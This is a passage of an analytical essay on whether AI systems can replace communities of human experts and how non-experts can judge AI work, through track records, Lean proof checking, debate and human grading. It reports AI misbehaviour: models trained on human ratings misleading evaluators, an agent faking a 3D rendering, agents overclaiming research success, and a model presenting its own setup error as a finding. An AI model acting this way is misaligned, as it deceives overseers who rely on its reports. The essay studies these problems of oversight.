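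When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, the answer included six books he had supposedly written. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one apparently did not exist, and two had titles adapted from books by other people. Collins imagines a newborn baby that can miraculously read and is given the internet instead of a family. He thinks the baby would not form a stable picture of the world either, so he does not attribute such errors to a lack of consciousness.

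Developers try to correct their models after this initial training, for example by having people rank answers and adjusting the model to favour the higher-ranked ones. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation. He doubts it can replace an upbringing, and he worries about who decides what it should contain. He suggests that a machine able to understand speech and recognise objects might instead grow up in a human family, as some chimpanzees did in earlier language experiments. He thinks future technology could make this possible.

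Collins worries most that machines will socialise people, who will gradually adopt the values of the machines' hidden controllers. Yet anyone who hopes AI systems will replace a community of human experts is proposing that machines socialise people, at least within a specialty. Newcomers who learned to talk about physics from a single company's model would have little to check its account against if that account was mistaken or slanted.

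Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) summarises a later paper by Collins, Thorne, Evans and Paul Newbury that identifies 13 weaknesses in these models. They argue that models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. They contrast this with the "classroom sensibility" that people acquire from an early age, which includes knowing when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Answering without a reliable basis would be a serious fault in a teacher, because much of what an outsider learns from physicists is which claims they doubt and which questions they cannot yet answer.

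The evidence for Collins's account is limited. He acknowledges that his description of infancy is speculative, and the list of books came from an early version of ChatGPT. Before publication, a referee told him that a later version no longer made such mistakes about his work. Collins replied that developers could have fixed this error by checking titles against a list, without removing the general tendency to invent things. If they had found a deeper solution, he wanted to know how it worked.

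Collins also admitted that he was not up to date with the technology and would have no hope of passing an imitation game as an AI researcher. He had long studied how people acquire knowledge but was judging the technology largely from outside, so his account of human learning deserves more weight than his expectations about what machines cannot do.

### The fringe paper and the Monty Hall problem

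Collins and Thorne make a similar case about scientific judgement. They argue that language models could not have recognised the paper as fringe work in the way that gravitational-wave physicists did, because the models had no part in the physicists' conversations. Collins and Thorne did not give the paper to any model, so they have not shown that a model would misjudge it. They accept that the statistics of physics writing might lead a model to a similar verdict, but object that a purely statistical standard would also exclude every radical innovation. The physicists knew they might be overlooking "an unknown Einstein", and they had once given some attention to an unlikely claim by Joseph Weber because he had earned their respect.

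If Collins and Thorne are right about how much scientists leave unwritten, a model meant to preserve the old language would have to learn from practitioners' conversations while there were still practitioners. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among the gravitational-wave physicists, where it could learn from their talk as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacked. People learn the broader culture before a specialty, and the model would need something similar. Collins and Thorne also warn against feeding models large amounts of speech without the boundaries that expert groups maintain around their own discussions.

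A preserved language could also change if the writing behind it changed. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had just promised a large research effort into possible causes of autism, including vaccines. Collins and Thorne planned to repeat the question to see whether new publications or political pressure on developers altered the answers. At present, medical researchers would notice such a change, but if a field's language survived only in a model, there might be nobody who could.

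Collins and Thorne's main experiment used a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

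In late April 2025 Collins and Thorne put this version to 20 language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All 20 recommended switching. None of the answers mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. The researchers also explained the original puzzle to a group of people before asking them the new question. They received 14 replies and excluded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they mainly disputed the original solution. The other ten people all considered that the goat might now be more valuable.

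The difference is striking even if all four excluded replies count as failures. Many of the 20 models were versions of the same few systems, and all are now old. The experiment also doesn't show why the models failed. Collins and Thorne argue that models do better on a puzzle after people have discussed it in writing or developers have inserted the answer, and that the models' reasoning has not improved.

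As evidence, Collins and Thorne cite Colin Fraser's 2023 version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the doors are transparent. ChatGPT still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon handle the apocalypse version too. Better reasoning would produce the same improvement, so a correct answer today would not show which explanation was right.

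One of Collins's trials does not fit his explanation well. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would presumably reveal where they were. Probably few people had written about this version, yet ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say they are still puzzled by how it did so.

The apocalypse test still identifies a fault that would matter in a teacher, since the models gave the standard answer even though the circumstances had changed. In his argument with Barry Barish, Collins could reply because he asked whether a change in the instrument's configuration made the standard reasoning unreliable. Someone who learned from a system that overlooked such changes might become fluent in the field's settled language without learning to ask such questions.

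### Machines that do the work

These criticisms apply to what models learn from human text. Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to be getting cleverer only because people are. This cannot fully explain how an AI system proves a theorem that no person had managed to prove, since it had no human proof to learn from. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines can contribute in fields close to their "hypernormal" sciences, where everyone agrees on the procedures. In *faking versus making*, the writer Dan Davies guesses that machines can get further from reading in mathematics and logic than in other fields, because axioms provide a path from known results to new ones. He expects more difficulty in fields where authorities disagree and later work can overturn accepted results.

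Mathematics and programming also give AI systems something to learn from besides text. A proof checker rejects a faulty step, and a faulty program fails its tests. These failures expose mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, as practice does for people. A system that learns from them does not need a human childhood to produce a correct proof. It might still be a poor judge of which problems deserve attention, which mathematicians learn partly from one another. In gravitational-wave physics, checking an idea about noise may mean rebuilding part of an instrument, so a system that only reads and writes would get much less correction.

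This difference affects the common description of language models as having only interactional expertise. That description is appealing because the models can talk about work they cannot do. Davies asks whether machines gain only something like the ability Collins describes from reading so much text, or whether they can also apply what they have learned to entirely new situations.

By Collins's definition, interactional expertise comes from immersion in conversation, so a model that has only read about a field does not have it. The term also understates the ability of a system that proves important new theorems. Such a system does the work of mathematics and adds to it, which is what Collins and Evans mean by contributory expertise.

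Collins and Evans hold that contributory experts always have interactional expertise as well, although it may remain hidden in people who are poor at reflecting on their work or talking about it. This may not be true of machines. A chess machine can outplay every human without having any language at all. In a machine, therefore, neither excellent work nor fluent talk about that work is evidence of the other.

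To replace a human community, AI systems would need to be able to do a field's work and discuss it, and what they said would have to reflect what they did. Mathematics and software are the most promising fields for this. The same language model can write a proof and then answer questions about it, and a student can check some of the answers against the proof.

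## The view that a small group of human practitioners is enough

Machines might not replace every human practitioner in a field. Collins and Evans suggest that a practice language declines without contact with people who practise, but they do not say that these people must be numerous or the best in the field. A few dozen physicists who kept building and running detectors might therefore be enough to preserve the language of gravitational-wave physics, even if AI systems built better detectors.

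### Why second best might do

Practitioners don't have to be the best in the world to find out that something they say about their work is wrong. LIGO's scientists learned they were wrong from unexpected noise, which would have appeared even if a machine had been running a better instrument elsewhere.

People would not have to do every part of the work either. Like the specialists in Collins's diagram, a physicist who designs mirror suspensions knows about her colleagues' noise modelling and data analysis mainly from talking with them. If AI systems took over the modelling and analysis, she would still have to coordinate with them, asking what they required of the suspension and understanding the answers well enough to argue. A few people in positions like hers might keep the whole project intelligible, and supervisors could learn about it by talking to them.

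A mixed community of this kind would have an advantage over one made up only of AI systems. The suspension designer could use her own work to check what the systems told her, by seeing whether a mirror moved as their noise model had predicted. She could do this only where her task overlapped with theirs, but an outsider who only questioned the systems could not do it at all.

The arrangement depends on the AI specialists discussing their work in terms that people can follow. If the AI specialists settled most matters among themselves, faster than anyone could read, the human specialist would receive little more than a list of requirements. People would also have to keep tasks that require them to talk to the rest of the field, such as designing a suspension rather than washing sediment cores.

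### When machines stop working as people do

The main objection is that a human group's talk, however rich and accurate, describes how humans do the work and may not help in judging machines that work differently. For example, people who race yachts can talk expertly about wind and sails, but that knowledge does not qualify them to assess a container ship's engine.

A group that kept building detectors in its own way would be in the yacht racers' position. It could avoid this by adopting the machines' methods, since using a method is easier than inventing it. Students work through proofs they could not have found, and musicians play pieces they could not have composed. Physicists could build a small prototype of a detector designed by an AI system, as LIGO's team did for its own design. They would be less skilled at the new method than the machines, but they would learn which of the system's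 statements about it were correct.

Some methods may be beyond any human practitioner. If a system owed its success to pursuing thousands of lines of argument at once, a person working through one of them would be doing something different. People also take years to master a method, so if the machines changed theirs every few months, the group would always be learning methods the machines had abandoned. A supervisor who knew that the group's understanding was slightly outdated might still find it useful, but it would be least reliable on the newest work.

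### How small the group could be

A handful of practitioners might keep a language going during their careers but still be too few to pass it on. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) modelled how groups lose skills in this way, using the case of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds of more specialised tools. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 3,000 years later. Bone tools then vanished from the record. Henrich proposed that the isolated Tasmanians lost their most difficult skills because they had too few people to learn from.

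In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The term α is the amount by which a learner typically falls short of the person they copy, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. The term β measures how much learners' results vary. Variation helps the group because it makes someone more likely to surpass the person they copied. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided distribution Henrich chose for learners' results, in which a few people do exceptionally well.

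In the formula, a group improves if its learners gain more by copying the best person than they lose in the copying. The best of N people is on average β ln N above the group's average, so learners gain that much by copying that person instead of an average one. They typically lose α in the copying, although the few exceptional learners raise the new average by 0.577β. The gain grows slowly with group size, because each doubling adds about 0.69β, whether the group grows from 20 people to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000.

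Setting the change to zero gives the size at which a group just maintains its skill:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

A group smaller than N* gets worse at a skill with each generation. Harder skills have a higher ratio of α to β and need a larger group, so a shrinking population can lose its complex skills while its simple ones continue to improve. Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer during the same period.

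He was writing about skills such as making nets and arrows. Applying the model to a practice language extends it, because "skill" then means how well someone can talk and judge, and "copying" means learning through immersion. Nobody seems to have measured α or β for a scientific field, so any numbers are only illustrative. If α is five times β, the threshold is exp(4.423), or about 83 people. A field of 200 that shrank by 5 per cent a year would fall below that threshold in year 18, when it would go from just under 84 people to 79.

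Nobody would notice the decline that year, because with 79 people average skill would fall by only about 0.05β per generation, and a generation of learners might last a decade or more. By year 40 there would be 26 people left, and average skill would fall by about 1.2β per generation. The threshold is also very sensitive to the ratio of α to β. If α were four times β, 31 people would be enough, and if it were six times β, the field would need 227. A government therefore couldn't use the model to decide how many physicists to keep. The model does give a reason to expect that some minimum exists, and that it is higher for fields that are harder to learn.

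### Who counts as part of the group

N is smaller than a headcount. There were about 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived, but Henrich estimated N at about 800 after leaving out children and older people and allowing for the division of labour between men and women. In a scientific field, someone whose employer forbade them to discuss their work would not count towards N.

Scattered groups can count as one if they stay in touch. In a simulation of African hunter-gatherers in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, small populations kept useful practices through hard times as long as they adopted practices from distant groups at least as fast as they lost their own. Five laboratories with 20 people each might do as well as one with 100 if their members talked regularly. But *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* cautions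 against simply counting the people who share information, because exactly how they pass it on also affects the result.

Specialisation complicates the calculation. If a field of 200 people has ten specialties of equal size, a newcomer to any one of them can learn its skills from only 20 practitioners, although all 200 share the practice language. If α were five times β for both the language and the skills, the number of people sharing the language would be well above the threshold of 83, but the number practising each specialty's skills would be below it. Members of the field might then keep talking well about their work for years while becoming worse at doing it.

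Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated populations divided into specialised guilds, each with its own knowledge, measured as a number of "tools". Small guilds could lose much of their knowledge by chance. A guild of 1,000 people always had between 2,766 and 2,964 tools, and a guild of 100 had between 306 and 395. A guild of 10 never had more than 12 and at times had none. Dividing into ten guilds increased total knowledge only in populations of more than 813 people. These figures depend on the chosen rates of invention and loss, but Ben-Oren and colleagues report that other values did not change the overall pattern.

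A small human group working among AI specialists would therefore have to choose between spreading out across the field's specialties and concentrating on one. If its members spread out, they would see more of the work at first hand, but each would have a skill that almost nobody else could teach. Concentrating on one specialty would make it easier to preserve, but they would know the rest of the field only from the AI systems' reports.

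### Doubts about the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that the result of Henrich's model depends on people copying the most skilled person. If everyone copies the most common behaviour, or only their own parent, the link between group size and skill disappears. They also pointed out that people can improve with practice, so a group that has lost its most gifted members can compensate by spending more time learning.

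Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the Tasmanian evidence. Bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they were easy to make. People broke long bones and rubbed the ends on something rough. The Tasmanians still made seaworthy bark canoes and woven baskets, which were harder to make. Looking beyond Tasmania, Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested the effect of population size alongside at least one other possible cause, such as environmental risk. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology, and neither had allowed for specialisation.

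Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the negative studies used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. They also cited evidence that people commonly learn first from their parents and later from anyone who is visibly more successful. In the model, even an occasional tendency to copy the best is enough. Learning mostly from parents slows the gain or loss of skill but does not change the threshold.

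This reply to the objection about copying works better for hunting or boat-building than for a practice language, because nobody becomes fluent by imitating a language's single best speaker. Collins learned by talking to many physicists until he could talk as they did, which is closer to copying what is common. Vaesen and colleagues found no link between group size and skill under that kind of copying. A small group might therefore pass on its way of talking more easily than the model implies, but it would still need enough practical work to find out when that way of talking was wrong.

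Laboratory experiments have also given conflicting results. In 2013 Maxime Derex and his colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, each player watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew his own version 15 times, seeing his teammates' designs and scores after every round. Most players began with worse tools than those in the video, but those in groups of 8 and 16 finished with tools that were as good or better. These two group sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of numbers may level off quickly. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse.

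Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to build paper planes in chains of eight "generations". Each student first studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation. In the chains where students studied only one plane, the planes flew 1.21 metres further by the end, while those in the other chains did not reliably improve. Students who had seen more planes copied them less faithfully, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Fay and colleagues note that larger groups did help in experiments on how languages evolve, where people interacted in pairs and so had to attend to only one partner at a time.

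Those experiments are closer to the way Collins learned physics. They suggest that a newcomer needs close conversation with one practitioner at a time, and that a larger community helps by supplying more such conversations. They do not establish a minimum size for a scientific field, because the participants spent a short time on simple tasks and no experiment of this kind can reproduce the decades over which a profession shrinks.

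### What AI tutors would change

An AI tutor could make a field easier to learn and so reduce α, for example by setting far more practice problems than a busy physicist would. In the example above, halving α without changing β would lower the threshold from 83 people to about 7, so a group far too small to survive without the tutor could last indefinitely.

The same tutor might also reduce β, because newcomers who all learned from one system would probably make the same mistakes and have fewer lucky ideas of their own. Halving both α and β would leave the threshold at 83. If α fell by half and β by 60 per cent, the threshold would rise to about 290, and the tutor would make the group more fragile even though each student learned more. A field could guard against this by using several different tutors, or by having newcomers train partly with human practitioners who disagreed with one another.

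A tutor whose own skill never declined would also stop losses from building up across generations, however small the group. In Henrich's model, losses build up because each generation copies the one before it. If every generation learned from the same unchanging tutor instead, each would fall short of the tutor by a similar amount. But the language the tutor taught would still fall behind the frontier of the field.

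How much AI tutors would reduce α over years of professional training is unknown. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes one case, in which an accountant at a restaurant chain, whom it calls Maya, had three months to build a revenue analysis system in software she had never used. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code, and it failed. She made progress when she began asking ChatGPT to explain the steps, and she checked its results against her own spreadsheets. She noticed, for example, when it gave her figures for a whole year instead of the days she had asked for.

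Maya also needed other people's help when ChatGPT kept repeating itself. She turned to a WhatsApp group of professionals with the same problem, and a controller in Mexico City showed her how he had structured his data. She already had 15 years of accounting experience when she started. Her case suggests that an AI tutor can help an experienced person learn a related skill, but not that it could give a newcomer the judgement she used to catch its mistakes.

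### Keeping a practice alive on purpose

A small group of practitioners may not survive unless somebody pays for it. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, employers have little reason to hire beginners, and without beginners there will eventually be no experienced practitioners. Rousse and Scapini therefore argue that organisations should create protected jobs for novices. Novices would do limited tasks with real consequences, and human colleagues would routinely review the results. Novices would also study a shared collection of AI failures and follow set procedures for checking a system's output.

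In what Rousse and Scapini call "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", a novice accountant would do only enough reconciliations by hand to recognise a typical case and sense when something was wrong. The novice would compare AI output with known examples, and a human mentor would explain why a particular result was or was not good enough. Rousse and Scapini think that AI can show an apprentice many more cases than a traditional apprenticeship could. They insist on the mentor because present systems are very capable but make erratic mistakes, and because they think a machine cannot teach someone which projects are worth undertaking or how to take responsibility for a failure.

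Rousse and Scapini propose this scheme but do not report a trial of it. It meets the objection about the frontier better than a group that preserved the old methods would, since apprentices would work with current systems on current problems. But it relies on mentors who can tell when the system is wrong. If AI systems came to outperform the mentors in every part of the work, the mentors would be judging systems more capable than they are, and their explanations of why a result was inadequate would become less trustworthy. Rousse and Scapini accept that the human who directs AI systems may turn out to be a transitional figure.

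Another approach is to keep a skill in reserve in case the technology that replaced it fails. The US Navy cut back its training in celestial navigation, which locates a ship by the sun and stars, after satellites made it unnecessary for everyday use. The Navy began to restore the training in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals.

A skill kept in reserve needs regular use. *Use it or lose it*, a modelling study of whether Neanderthals could have relied on wildfires to light their campfires, found that simulated groups lost the practice more often than they kept it, largely because people forgot skills they had no occasion to use. Navigators can avoid this by taking a sextant reading on any clear night and comparing it with the satellite position. Celestial navigation also stays valid because the stars move predictably.

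The reserve would give a navigator an independent position, and a large disagreement with the satellite receiver's position would show that something was wrong. It would not teach the navigator how the receiver works or how to find a fault in its software. Physicists who kept a detector of their own design running could check an AI system's detector in a similar way, as long as theirs was sensitive enough to pick up some of the same signals. They could do this without understanding the new machine, but would need more than their own detector to work out why the two disagreed.

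## The view that judging AI does not require this expertise

A navigator who checks a satellite receiver's position against a sextant reading is judging a machine without knowing how it works. People judge most experts this way. Passengers choose between airlines without being able to follow a conversation between pilots, and patients can often tell whether a treatment has helped. If supervisors could judge AI systems in the same way, they would not need to speak the language of the work, and they could still supervise if interactional expertise were lost.

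In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks what evidence such a judge could use. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none he trusts, and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, agreement from other experts, and other experts' appraisals of the two. He was writing about human experts, and some of these sources work less well when the expert is an AI system.

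### Argument, agreement and appraisal

An expert's argument usually contains many statements that only specialists can check, which Goldman calls esoteric. A novice can't assess these or tell how strongly they support the conclusion, but he can notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one always does and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much.

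How smoothly a language model writes is almost no evidence of whether it is right, because it writes fluently either way. The pattern of objections and answers may still help if two systems really argue against each other. It would not have helped much in the argument between Collins and Barry Barish. Each man had an answer to what the other said, and a listener had to know some physics to see why an untested configuration was a problem for Barish.

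Agreement among experts is useful only if they are partly independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and expert X accepts 80 per cent of true claims of this kind and 20 per cent of false ones. X's acceptance multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, so the novice should be 80 per cent confident. If a second expert, Y, also accepts the claim, Goldman's analysis tells the novice to multiply the odds again by

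P(Y accepts | X accepts and the claim is true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts and the claim is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and works independently, this ratio is also 4, and the novice's confidence rises to 94 per cent. If Y accepts whatever X accepts, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

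Copies of one AI model fall between independence and blind following. A second copy may avoid a random slip the first made, but not a mistake that comes from their shared training. A novice could estimate how dependent models are on each other by counting how often they make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that an expert's opinion is always worthless when it depends on another expert's. That seems right when the novice does not know how reliable the other expert is. An engineer who compared ten AI systems before choosing one may now accept everything it tells her, but her choice is still evidence that the system is good.

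Her choice is an informal appraisal. Degrees and professional licences are formal appraisals, and Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. AI systems can take examinations too, but once a system outperforms every human examiner, the examiners have to judge a candidate more capable than they are, and such judgments are much less reliable.

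Other AI systems could do the appraising, though in one study a model became useful at it by learning from people who knew the field. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, James Evans (2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27 per cent better than the leading models and closed the gap to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

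Machines do better when they can test the work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's. Most of the studies trained or examined fairly small language models, so a reviewer could rerun them. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the code.

### Interests and track records

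A novice can often find out whether an expert has a reason to favour one answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can take a study's sponsor into account without knowing anything about cancer.

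Although an AI system has no salary to protect, its developer wants to sell it. Training can also bias a system's reports about its own work, because graders who reward work that looks successful may teach the system to report success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" (Owen and Bye, 2026), describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's improvement.

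Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one expert's financial interest, because it is harder for a novice to detect. If all the leading AI systems learned from similar text and similar rewards, comparing them would not reveal the bias they shared.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. To use it, the novice has to know which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman argues that he can learn this without being an expert, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could not have identified a fault can see that the car starts after the repair. If an expert repeatedly finds the right answer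 among innumerable possible ones, luck is not a plausible explanation.

This evidence is easy to collect about AI systems because they can attempt the same kind of task thousands of times. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it won 17 per cent, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. Each run ends in a clear win or loss, so someone who has never played can make the comparison.

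Even a perfect record is weak evidence about rare failures. A system that fails once in every 100 tasks still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 in a row. A supervisor who has seen 300 successes and no failures can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and people build far too few gravitational-wave detectors to provide a record that long. The record is also useful only if the new tasks resemble the old ones, and the supervisor has to start a new one when the developer replaces the model.

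People also cannot tell from a system's track record whether it is right in a particular case. Picking out the failures gets harder as systems improve, even for people with interactional expertise. Suppose a system gets 980 of 1,000 tasks right, and a knowledgeable supervisor spots 80 per cent of its failures but also objects to 10 per cent of its correct work. She will raise 114 objections, of which 98 will be mistaken. If she overruled the system whenever she objected, she would make more errors than a novice who always trusted it. Her objections would be useful only if someone could investigate them without unreasonable effort or expense.

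Goldman's conclusion was mixed. He pointed out that a juror cannot investigate the track records of rival expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for giving up the problem as Goldman framed it. Supervisors of AI systems are often better placed than jurors, because they can test a system further or wait to see how its work turns out.

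### A proof that nobody has to read

A computer check can show whether a particular piece of work is correct, which a track record cannot. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

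The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Reading one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed a version that appeared on 25 November and had only 76,000 lines.

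A proof in Lean consists of definitions, a statement and steps leading to the statement. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. A person who knows no number theory can run the check and get the same result as a number theorist. Supervisors therefore do not need practice language to find out whether the conclusion follows.

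The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had addressed this problem before Claude proved it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding the theory of the zeta function to Lean's library, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. Under this statement, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. Mathematicians normally leave the function undefined at 1, but Lean requires a value everywhere, so the library assigns one and the statement excludes that point. A reader has to know something about both Lean and the zeta function to see that this is harmless.

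An earlier attempt at the hypothesis had trouble with a similar detail. Its author admits in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* to having misunderstood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's domain, a mistake another member had pointed out. The author then posted a rebuilt version, saying that it proved the hypothesis instead of merely defining it and no longer used added axioms or "sorry", a word that makes Lean accept a step without proof. A program can find the axioms and the missing steps, but noticing that a definition describes the wrong object requires someone who knows the right one.

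Two theorems can also be equally correct but differ in importance. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in two rival projects on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that this can happen without any such force, a result that Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A computer can check both proofs, but people need to know the subject to judge how much the force matters.

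Sometimes it is hard even to decide what the formal statement should be. OpenAI's AI also proved that a version of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. To check that proof, people had to judge whether the Lean code expressed what physicists mean by such a theory. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Other people had to rely on experts chosen by a company with a stake in the result.

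Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is worth proving. A computer could prove true statements about arithmetic forever, and almost all of them would be pointless. Lean's website describes a project called Tau Ceti, in which people still choose which mathematics to pursue and draw up roadmaps for it, while AI systems write and review the code and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

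### Work that people have to grade

Most work has no equivalent of the kernel. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do the jobs of its staff. In October 2026, as Mantell and Stewart describe, it gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help.

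A model's score was the share of the requirements for human employees that its work met. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean Epoch could hand over 65 per cent of its work, because it would have rejected every piece or asked for changes if an employee had submitted it.

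Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A novice relying on the index would have considered them about equally good, and it took people who knew the work to find the difference. The models preferred their own output to better human work, so they could not have replaced those people as graders.

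A mistake from the October round shows what a grader has to know. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could use, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who did not know how such experiments work would have seen a clear and interesting result. To find the fault, the graders had to consider how the experiment was set up, much as Collins did when he asked Barish about power recycling.

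### Novices with AI helpers

AI systems might help novices to find such faults. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides between them. Goldman thought novices could learn from this kind of exchange. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 with help from either two debating systems or a single AI adviser. Accuracy was 10 per cent higher with debate. The gain was about 15 per cent for people who started with mainstream beliefs about the disease and about 5 per cent for sceptics.

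Other evidence is less encouraging. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about long texts or programs the model had written. Training on human ratings made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People became 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers to the reading questions and 18 points more likely to accept incorrect programs.

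In both studies, the researchers could score people's judgements because they already had the right answers. Such experiments show how close novices can get to what human experts know, but they cannot directly show how well novices would judge work that no human expert could assess.

An AI helper may also overlook the same things as the system it is judging. In the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, GPT-5.5 faked a rendered image of a 3D design. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, a judge could catch the fake only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry, and AI judges run into the same limits as the AI workers they grade.

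### Deciding what counts as success

The faked rendering might have satisfied a client who wanted only an attractive picture, but it would not have satisfied one who meant to build the object. A track record can't be judged until somebody has decided what counts as success, and in many fields only people who know the work can decide this well. Epoch's staff could set a standard because they did the work themselves. If they stopped, other people could keep using the old list of requirements, but might not notice when an item became pointless or a new one was needed.

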